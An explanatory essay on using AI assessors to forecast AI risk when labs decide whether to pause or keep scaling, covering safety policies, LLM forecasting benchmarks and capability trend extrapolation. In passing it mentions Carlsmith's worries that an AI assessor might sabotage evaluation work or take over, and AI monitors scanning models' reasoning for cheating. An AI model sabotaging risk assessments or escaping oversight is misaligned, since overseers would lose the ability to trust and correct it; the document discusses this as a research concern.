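# Using AI to assess and forecast AI risk when deciding whether to pause or continue scaling

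## The decision to pause or continue, and what an AI assessor could add

Companies that build the most capable AI systems must decide whether to pause or continue before they start a larger training run, before they let their own staff use the resulting model, and before they release it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a path, from research to internal use to release, with a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. Each time, the company must judge a danger that has not yet appeared. Nobody can test a model that does not exist, and a finished model may behave differently among millions of users than it did in the laboratory.

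One proposal is to give part of this judgement to an AI assessor, an AI system that people use to estimate the risk of another AI system or of a planned step in AI development. People would use its estimates to decide whether to continue scaling or pause. Scaling means building more capable systems with more computing power, data and training. A pause is a temporary stop to training, internal use or release, with a condition for resuming.

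The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation face a similar problem, and have long used structured methods to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, notes that AI developers do not yet use such methods widely.

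### From evidence to a decision

An AI assessor can change what a laboratory does only if five steps succeed in order. First, someone gathers evidence about existing systems. Second, a person or an AI uses that evidence to forecast what the next system will be able to do. Third, that person or AI uses the forecast to estimate harm. Fourth, the people with authority believe the estimate. Fifth, they act on it, possibly at great expense.

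An invented example shows how the products along this chain differ. A laboratory tests its current model on ten simulated break-ins to company networks, and the model completes four. This test result is a fact about one model under one set of conditions. A capability forecast is a dated, checkable prediction about a future system: "with ten times the computing power, our next model will complete at least nine of the ten by June; probability 70%". A risk estimate is about harm: "if we let that model work on our internal network, there is a 3% chance that it breaks into an outside organisation within three months". A recommendation is about what to do: "do not start the run until an outside team has tried to break our containment".

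These are easy to confuse. A model that succeeds at nine break-ins out of ten may be less dangerous than one that succeeds at four, if the company keeps the first away from the internet and gives a million strangers access to the second. Two directors can also agree on the 3% and disagree about the recommendation, because they differ on the downsides of delay or on what the company would do with the extra time.

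The chain is also fragile because all five links must hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real links are not independent, since a good forecasting record gives people a reason to believe the next estimate. Still, an assessor could forecast very well and have no effect on the decision because another link failed.

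### The rules that laboratories already have

Many developers have written down in advance how they will make this decision, in documents called frontier safety policies. These policies, which are usually voluntary, set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without further protection. The level of ability that triggers the extra protection is called a capability threshold. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company tightens its security and restricts access. Bengio and colleagues call these rules "if-then commitments" and count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

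The consequences range widely. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It separates conditions for halting deployment from conditions for halting development, and a promise to halt development is much bigger. In the OpenAI policy that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a model with "High" ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards. A "Critical" model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and the company is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a stated standard. These tiers may not last, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was redrafting the policy after Astra, a model then in preparation, came near the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

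Under a threshold rule, a test result leads almost directly to an action. The people who choose the threshold do the forecasting and risk estimation once, beforehand. That makes the rule quick to apply and fairly hard to dispute when the result comes in. But the rule depends heavily on the test, and Song and colleagues concede that current tests cannot yet rule out that a model has a given harmful ability. In 2025, several developers could not exclude the possibility that new models had crossed a threshold, or would turn out to have crossed one on further testing, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. An AI assessor might be useful in the many cases like these, where the tests don't establish whether a model is safe or dangerous.

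Pausing became an actual practice in 2026, when OpenAI paused internal training and held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch.

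OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Even a perfect version would measure only ability, so somebody would still have to work out what harm follows from it.

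### Carlsmith's three security factors

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simple model of where such judgements fit. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three abilities, which he calls security factors, decide whether that happens:

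- Safety progress extends the range, for example through better control over what an AI system is motivated to do.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to "track and forecast the level of risk" that a given kind of AI development involves.
- Capability restraint holds the frontier back when going further would be unsafe.

He compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. A heat lamp melts the slime (safety progress), a weak flashlight shows where it is (risk evaluation), and the party must be able to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

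Risk evaluation in this framework covers where both lines are now and where the next step would put them. An assessor therefore needs to predict how capable the next model will be and also evaluate the developer's monitoring, its computer security, and how far it can shape the model's behaviour. Those facts about the developer may be harder to get than benchmark scores, and some of them are embarrassing to the developer.

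In a comment on Carlsmith's following essay, *AI for AI safety*, the researcher John Wentworth argued that the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one it could deploy safely given how its staff actually coordinate. He also asked who evaluates the risk, how the results reach the people who decide, and why those people would act on them. Carlsmith answered that he had traded some subtlety for simplicity. That seems fair for a toy model, but Wentworth's questions concern the last two links of the chain, which the model doesn't represent separately. Wentworth did accept the split between risk evaluation and the other two factors as the ordinary one between knowing and acting.

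### What AI labour could do for risk evaluation

In the same essay, Carlsmith lists ways AI systems could help. They could design and run the tests. They could draft safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, and look for flaws in them. They could produce new evidence about risk, for instance by building "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. They could also improve the general scientific understanding of how AI systems work, which everything else on the list depends on.

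He singles out forecasting because a forecast gives a number that can eventually be checked against what happened. Developers can use the outcomes to train the forecaster, and everyone else can use them to judge its accuracy. A safety case can't be checked in this way. The advantage is smaller for the questions that matter most here, because a forecast of catastrophe resolves too late for anyone to learn from it, but a track record on nearer-term questions is still more than most human experts on AI risk can show.

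Carlsmith then argues that better risk evaluation makes individual actors more cautious, because it helps them understand what will happen if they take a given step. On this view, some laboratories press on partly because they do not see the danger clearly, and would stop for their own sake if they did. In a later essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, illustrates this with numbers. Suppose the probability of human extinction is 50% if one country rushes ahead to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, there is a case for racing too. But if the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and even a selfish government may well decide that winning is not worth that. This only deters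 a government that believes numbers roughly like these, since one that thinks the risk is 1% in every case will race regardless.

So the claim holds for actors who don't know enough. It applies much less to those who already know enough but lack the will to act. Carlsmith acknowledges this, saying he is unsure how far AI labour alone would help if political will is the main obstacle to a pause.

Better evaluation can also support a decision to continue. Carlsmith doubts that a single long pause is the right picture and prefers something like a responsible scaling policy (Anthropic's name for its frontier safety policy), with a red or green light at each new level of capability. He also takes into account the harm done by delay at each red light. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence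 would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts mainly the survival of civilisation or the lives of people now living. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years at least. An assessor asked for a recommendation therefore has to forecast how fast the risk would fall during a pause, as well as estimate the risk today.

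### Why not leave it to people?

An AI assessor could help partly by reading more material and updating its estimates faster than people can. Developers already use AI systems to check other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating and to pick out suspicious transcripts from experiments, as Carlsmith points out, and a human team could read only a small fraction of that material. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Even an expert panel's report may describe a model that is several months old. An AI assessor could redo its estimate whenever new test results came in, including halfway through a training run, when the developer would still lose fairly little by stopping.

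The most important consideration is that AI may start to speed up AI research. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which more capable systems help to build still more capable ones. If risk assessment stays at human speed during this loop, it will fall further and further behind the systems being assessed. He argues that safety work needs a matching loop, in which safe AI systems strengthen all three security factors. Forethought's *AI tools for existential security* adds that a group can often speed up a useful application, such as an AI forecasting system, without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need consensus.

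### The danger of counting on a late warning

These points could be read as a reason to keep scaling now and rely on the assessor to warn of danger. Carlsmith sees merit in the reasoning for a late pause. He describes a "sweet spot" at which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve risk evaluation and safety research but cannot yet overpower humanity. If the world can sustain only a limited amount of restraint, pausing at that stage achieves more than pausing earlier, because AI systems can do this work during the pause.

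He also acknowledges problems with this view. The amount of restraint available may not be fixed, because early pauses give governments and companies practice and create institutions that make later pauses easier. People who race "to the brink of destruction" while promising to stop at the last second deserve scepticism, because they may not try to stop and may have built up too much momentum by then. The sweet spot may be very narrow or may not exist. An AI assessor might become able to judge the danger of the next system only when that danger arrives, or well after AI systems have learned to speed up AI research. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the race to build advanced AI, go further and want the world to stop first and improve human minds before anyone returns to the problem.

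Carlsmith raises three core objections to his own programme: people may fail to evaluate the AI's work, the AI may sabotage it, and an AI able to help may also be able to take over. These all concern whether the assessor deserves trust, but two of his lesser worries would apply even to an honest and accurate assessor. The idea may provide cover for people who want to push ahead with dangerous development, since a laboratory can easily say "we will know when to stop". It may also make everyone else complacent about how much work humans still have to do. He mentions both only in a footnote, which seems too little for the first. A company can cite a future assessor as a reason to continue today, and nothing in the plan obliges the company to stop if the assessor never arrives.

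His later essay offers a partial remedy, which he calls "building the brakes." Governments and companies would prepare to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that they must. This work can begin before anyone has a good AI assessor, and without it, they could do little in response to even a timely and correct warning.

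## How language models make forecasts, and how accurate they are

Carlsmith singled out forecasting because people can eventually compare a forecast with what happened. Since 2024, researchers have tested forecasts by language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) this way on thousands of questions about elections, prices, conflicts and sport. In 2024, the best systems were roughly as accurate as ordinary survey respondents. By autumn 2026, they were about as accurate as skilled human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

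### Inside a forecasting system

Every forecasting question needs a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a yes. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. The answer was yes only if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power. Without the word "intact", forecasters could have disagreed about whether an explosion on the pad counted.

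"Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models" describes one of the first systems to come near the accuracy of a crowd of competitive forecasters. A language model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. For a question about an election, it searches for campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. A cheaper model rates the relevance of each article found, using its title and first 250 words, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The cheaper model then summarises the rest, and the system gives the fifteen most relevant summaries to the forecasting model.

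Following its instructions, that model restates the question, gives arguments for each outcome, weighs them and settles on a first estimate. It then checks whether the estimate is too confident or not confident enough, and compares it with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that also runs its own bots, uses a shorter prompt to ask the model what would happen if nothing changed, and to tell it that good forecasters give extra weight to that outcome because the world usually changes slowly.

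A single estimate is noisy, so Halawi and colleagues collect six, three from a standard model given different instructions and three from a version with extra training. They combine these with a trimmed mean, which reduces the effect of extreme estimates. If the six were 55%, 60%, 62%, 65%, 70% and 95%, dropping the highest and lowest would leave an average of about 64%. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of its strongest bots, groups of two to ten did somewhat better than the top bot alone, but larger groups, which included weaker bots, did worse.

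The last stage is recalibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If they happen 30% of the time, a simple correction is to raise future 20% forecasts to 30%. Halawi and colleagues tried standard corrections and found no benefit, because the combined forecasts were already well calibrated. But their system tended to hedge, and it rarely gave very low probabilities even when the crowd rightly did. They suspect the models' safety training is responsible. This hedging is a problem for a system that might one day have to distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.2% one.

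### The Brier score, and learning from outcomes

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

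The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term measures the error in the forecast probability, and it is zero when f = p. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% gets 0.25. The first term comes from uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. It is large for a coin toss and tiny for a question whose answer is nearly certain, so a Brier score means little without knowing how hard the questions were.

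On a test set of 914 questions, the crowd scored 0.149 and Halawi and colleagues' full system scored 0.179. The system's score worsened to 0.186 without the extra training, and to 0.206 without both the training and the news search, about the same as the best unaided model. So most of the gain came from reading the news. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another such system, also describes search as arguably the most important component. The choice of search provider seems to matter much less, as Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* found no clear difference between providers.

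Halawi and colleagues did the extra training on questions whose answers were already known. They generated 16 attempts for each question and kept those that scored better than the crowd. They discarded any that were more than 0.15 away from the crowd's forecast, because training on wild guesses that happened to come true would make the model overconfident.

Reinforcement learning makes more direct use of outcomes. The model makes a forecast, the outcome determines its score, and training makes high-scoring forecasts more likely. No human needs to grade the reasoning. According to *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), LightningRod, a company that builds AI forecasters, trained a model on 100,000 past questions. Developers want so many questions partly because the reward is noisy, since a sensible 90% forecast still fails one time in ten. Training on later events first can also reveal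 the answers to questions about earlier ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a model trained on who won an election has learned something about who won the primaries.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a running test that uses only questions with no known answer at the time of the forecast. A new set of 1,000 questions comes out every two weeks. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or post probabilities. Dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, come from templates applied to regularly updated statistics. Participants forecast each dataset question at eight time horizons, from seven days to ten years.

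In July 2024 the researchers put 200 of these questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096, the public's 0.121, and the best language model's 0.122. That model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was given the crowd's current forecast on the market questions. The best model without those forecasts scored 0.136.

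No human group has answered a new round since, which makes it difficult to compare later models with people. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) used two models to link the two periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the same 2024 questions as the humans, and GPT-4.1 answered questions throughout 2025–26. Both models took part in six rounds in 2025, in which GPT-4.1 scored about 0.015 better. Adding 0.015 to a newer model's lead over GPT-4.1 gives its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can be compared directly with the humans.

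To avoid crediting a model for a lucky round, Abaluck also chose each round's "best" model using only earlier results. The best models had improved since 2024 (p = 0.013, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1.3% of the time). They were near the public median and still below the superforecasters. The link between the periods is fairly imprecise, since the largest deviation in a single round was 0.026, about the size of the gap between the public and the superforecasters in 2024. Averaging over six rounds makes it more precise, but his comparison of the models with people is still approximate.

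A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported a more favourable result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It could no longer statistically distinguish the top systems, from a company called Cassi AI and from xAI and Google DeepMind, from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These values mean that the data don't show a clear difference between the systems and superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. Cassi's system, which follows much the same plan as Halawi and colleagues' but with newer models, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The result probably differs from Abaluck's partly because the institute ranked the newest purpose-built systems, while he looked at models across 2025–26 as a whole.

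Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection, that the human forecasts in the comparison were collected in 2024, is sound. The institute lists the same caveat and plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's further complaint that the superforecasters worked largely alone seems overstated, because Karger and colleagues let them see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise.

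### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by asking people and bots the same questions in the same season. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The tournament then under way was much closer than earlier ones. Ten professionals and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative numbers mean that the professionals were more accurate, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Ranked individually, nine of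 the ten professionals finished above every bot.

AIs have also improved in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to both people and machines. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British startup Mantic came eighth, the first AI to reach the top ten. One from Preseen came third in the spring of 2026, and on 5 September 2026 an AI won. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, and humans came third and fourth. The article doesn't give the points, so it is unclear how close the finish was. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak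 on a cruise ship would reach at least five people who had not been passengers.

Ranking high among hundreds of entrants is less impressive than it sounds, because many of them hardly take part. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis by Metaculus, notes that one of its standard bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Luck matters too, because a Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Liang's bot was also leading a separate AI-only competition in September, however, which makes pure luck less likely. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls these contests "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head trials, even though its author works with Preseen.

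The evidence on this kind of question better supports rough parity than AI superiority. Even parity would matter for risk assessment, because AI forecasts are much cheaper and faster. The Hindustan Times article reports that a superforecaster forecast costs more than $10,000 and takes a week's work, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

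### How a forecaster can look better than it is

Tests on past events are the least trustworthy, because the model may remember what happened. Telling it to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). Paleka and colleagues describe subtler leaks. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' data had resolved early and gave away the answer in this way, so their system's score may be slightly too high. Search engines also leak later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently features the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

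ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid these leaks because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are submitted. Copying from market prices is harder to prevent. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, measured how much copying the market price improves scores on ForecastBench's market questions. On the benchmark's newer scale, constant 50% forecasts score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none beat it convincingly after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

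The superforecasters (75.6) and Cassi (76.6) came closest. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because others had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, but the institute had named Cassi because it led the same leaderboard, so its score may still partly reflect luck. This matters for an AI assessor because it has no market price to copy when a laboratory asks about an unreleased model and the laboratory's own security.

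Tournaments can also reward gambling. Honest forecasts get the best Brier score on average, but a contestant who wants to come first cares about the best case. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who faces many questions that depend on one evenly balanced election. Forecasting as if one side were certain to win gives it a 50% chance of an excellent total, which would probably beat an honest rival's.

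The questions may be too easy or too trivial. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders regarded them as nearly settled. *AIA Forecaster* criticizes questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The ten-year forecasts from 2024 will not resolve until 2034.

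### The distance to catastrophic risk

Abaluck gives an example of a question a regulator would want answered: if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, without stronger biological safeguards, will an AI-assisted biological incident kill at least a million people by June 2029? This question differs from a Cup question in almost every way that affects accuracy.

The event is rare, and the Brier score barely penalizes errors about rare events. If the true chance is 3% and the assessor estimates 0.3%, the error adds (0.03 − 0.003)², or about 0.0007, to the expected score. That is less than a thirtieth of the gap between the public's and the superforecasters' scores in 2024. An assessor could therefore underestimate every rare danger by a factor of ten and still rank first on a leaderboard.

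The question also spans years, while the Cup covers four months. A forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better for long-range forecasts, though competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. Human long-range forecasts have also had little testing. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament to forecast long-term risks to humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could check them on only 38 near-term questions by mid-2025.

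A decision to release or pause needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if somebody takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed for the paper expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new benchmark is in preparation.

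Finally, nothing like the event has happened before. Leaning towards the status quo works well on most tournament questions, but for an unprecedented harm it pushes the estimate towards zero regardless of the real danger. Without a base rate, a forecaster has to reason from what the next model will be able to do, and even the best forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

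## Forecasting the capabilities of the next AI systems

A forecaster with no base rate for catastrophe can still use the record of AI progress, which has followed several fairly regular trends. An AI assessor could fit these trends and adjust them for whatever it knows about the next model. The hard part is choosing a trend, because trends that fit the past reasonably well can soon diverge widely.

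### From computing power to skill

The most regular trend connects computing power to training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. (Perplexity, the measure in OpenAI's proposed thresholds, is the same quantity on a different scale.) A typical scaling law is

L(C) = E + aC⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is the computing power that goes into training, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Developers estimate E, a and b from small, cheap runs, and can then predict the loss of an expensive run before they start it. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would remove about 11% of the loss above E. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND, count scaling laws among the few inputs to AI forecasts that carry a real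 predictive signal.

But the risks depend on a model's skills, which are much harder to predict than its loss. One reason is that many tasks are long chains of steps. Suppose a break-in to a company network takes 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰), and one that does so 99% of the time succeeds in 82%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task. Skill also depends on what happens after the main training run. Reinforcement learning, better tools and more time to reason can all make a model more capable without changing the loss that the scaling law predicted. Many forecasters therefore extrapolate skill directly instead of predicting it from loss.

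### Extending METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original method, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out and re-analyse, the chance p that an AI completes a task of length t follows

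log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α and β are fitted separately for each AI. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. Release dates play no part in this fit. The exponential growth in horizons is something METR observed, and the method doesn't assume it.

If the horizon is now H hours and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) hours after t months. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon a year later would be 12 × 2³ = 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. With a doubling time of seven months, it would be 12 × 2^(12/7), or about 39 hours, roughly one working week. After two years, the horizon would be 768 hours with the four-month doubling time and about 129 hours with the seven-month one.

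METR (2026) found that time horizons have doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, since GPT-2. Recent progress has been faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Forecasters have to judge whether that argument is right, which they can't do by curve fitting alone.

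The starting point is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. With a four-month doubling time, those figures become 40 and 528 hours after a year. Over a single year, uncertainty about today's model therefore matters more than the choice between the two trends. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. This also makes the estimate more sensitive to details of the analysis. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, equivalent to about 1.3 months of progress at a four-month doubling time (METR, 2026).

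METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it then used. Both one-year extrapolations above exceed 16 hours, so METR could not have used that suite to tell which was right. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, which is discouraging for the prospect of using AI as an assessor soon.

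A further problem is that the same proportional increase in the horizon can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. By Lee's figures, the horizon grew from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 with OpenAI's o1, doubling about every six months. Most of that growth was in the range where difficulty barely rises. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months, even though each doubling was a larger step in difficulty. If these estimates are roughly right, recent progress is even more impressive than the doubling times suggest.

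A forecast can depend more on the choice of measure than on the choice of period. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design AI experiments and learn from the results, and compared them with human experts. One measure was how much less computing time a model needs than the best expert to reach the same score. Frontier models' advantage on this measure had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. The doubling time was 14.6 months when measured by the final score, using the same runs on the same eight tasks. Over a year, the first trend implies a sixteenfold improvement and the second less than a doubling.

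### Anthropic's measure of its own trajectory

A composite index doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale, where a model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can then compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that a point on the index, unlike an hour of human work, has no everyday meaning.

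Anthropic uses an internal version of this index to check whether its progress is speeding up, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. Anthropic combined data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch, with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It took the best score of each Claude model that had advanced the company's frontier and plotted these scores over time. It then fitted one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean capability was rising twice as fast as before.

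The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three recent models marked the break between the lines. So progress had sped up, but the estimate of how much was very imprecise, because each line rested on only a few models and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. A bend in the slope might be a sign of this, but Anthropic concluded that it was not. The staff responsible for the gains said in interviews that they had achieved them without much help from AI. The bend also came before Mythos Preview could have contributed to later models. When the company looked into several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution, it found that the contributions were smaller than reported.

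Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly a fortyfold gain, because research also needs computing power. If progress grows as a power of productivity, a fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic concedes that they are also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, though it gave outside reviewers more detail.

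Seven months later, after investigating Anthropic with unusually deep access, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic's judgement in April may still have been correct, since METR's estimate covers later models, including unreleased ones. But the judgement was soon out of date, and a slope fitted to finished models can reveal an acceleration only after it has begun.

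### How well people have forecast AI progress

This acceleration surprised many specialists. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Longer-range forecasts have moved much earlier. In the surveys of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. An unbiased forecaster should revise later about as often as earlier, but expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power have all moved earlier. This suggests that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, though it does not prove that the new dates are right. In 2026, the Forecasting Research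 Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating AI progress.

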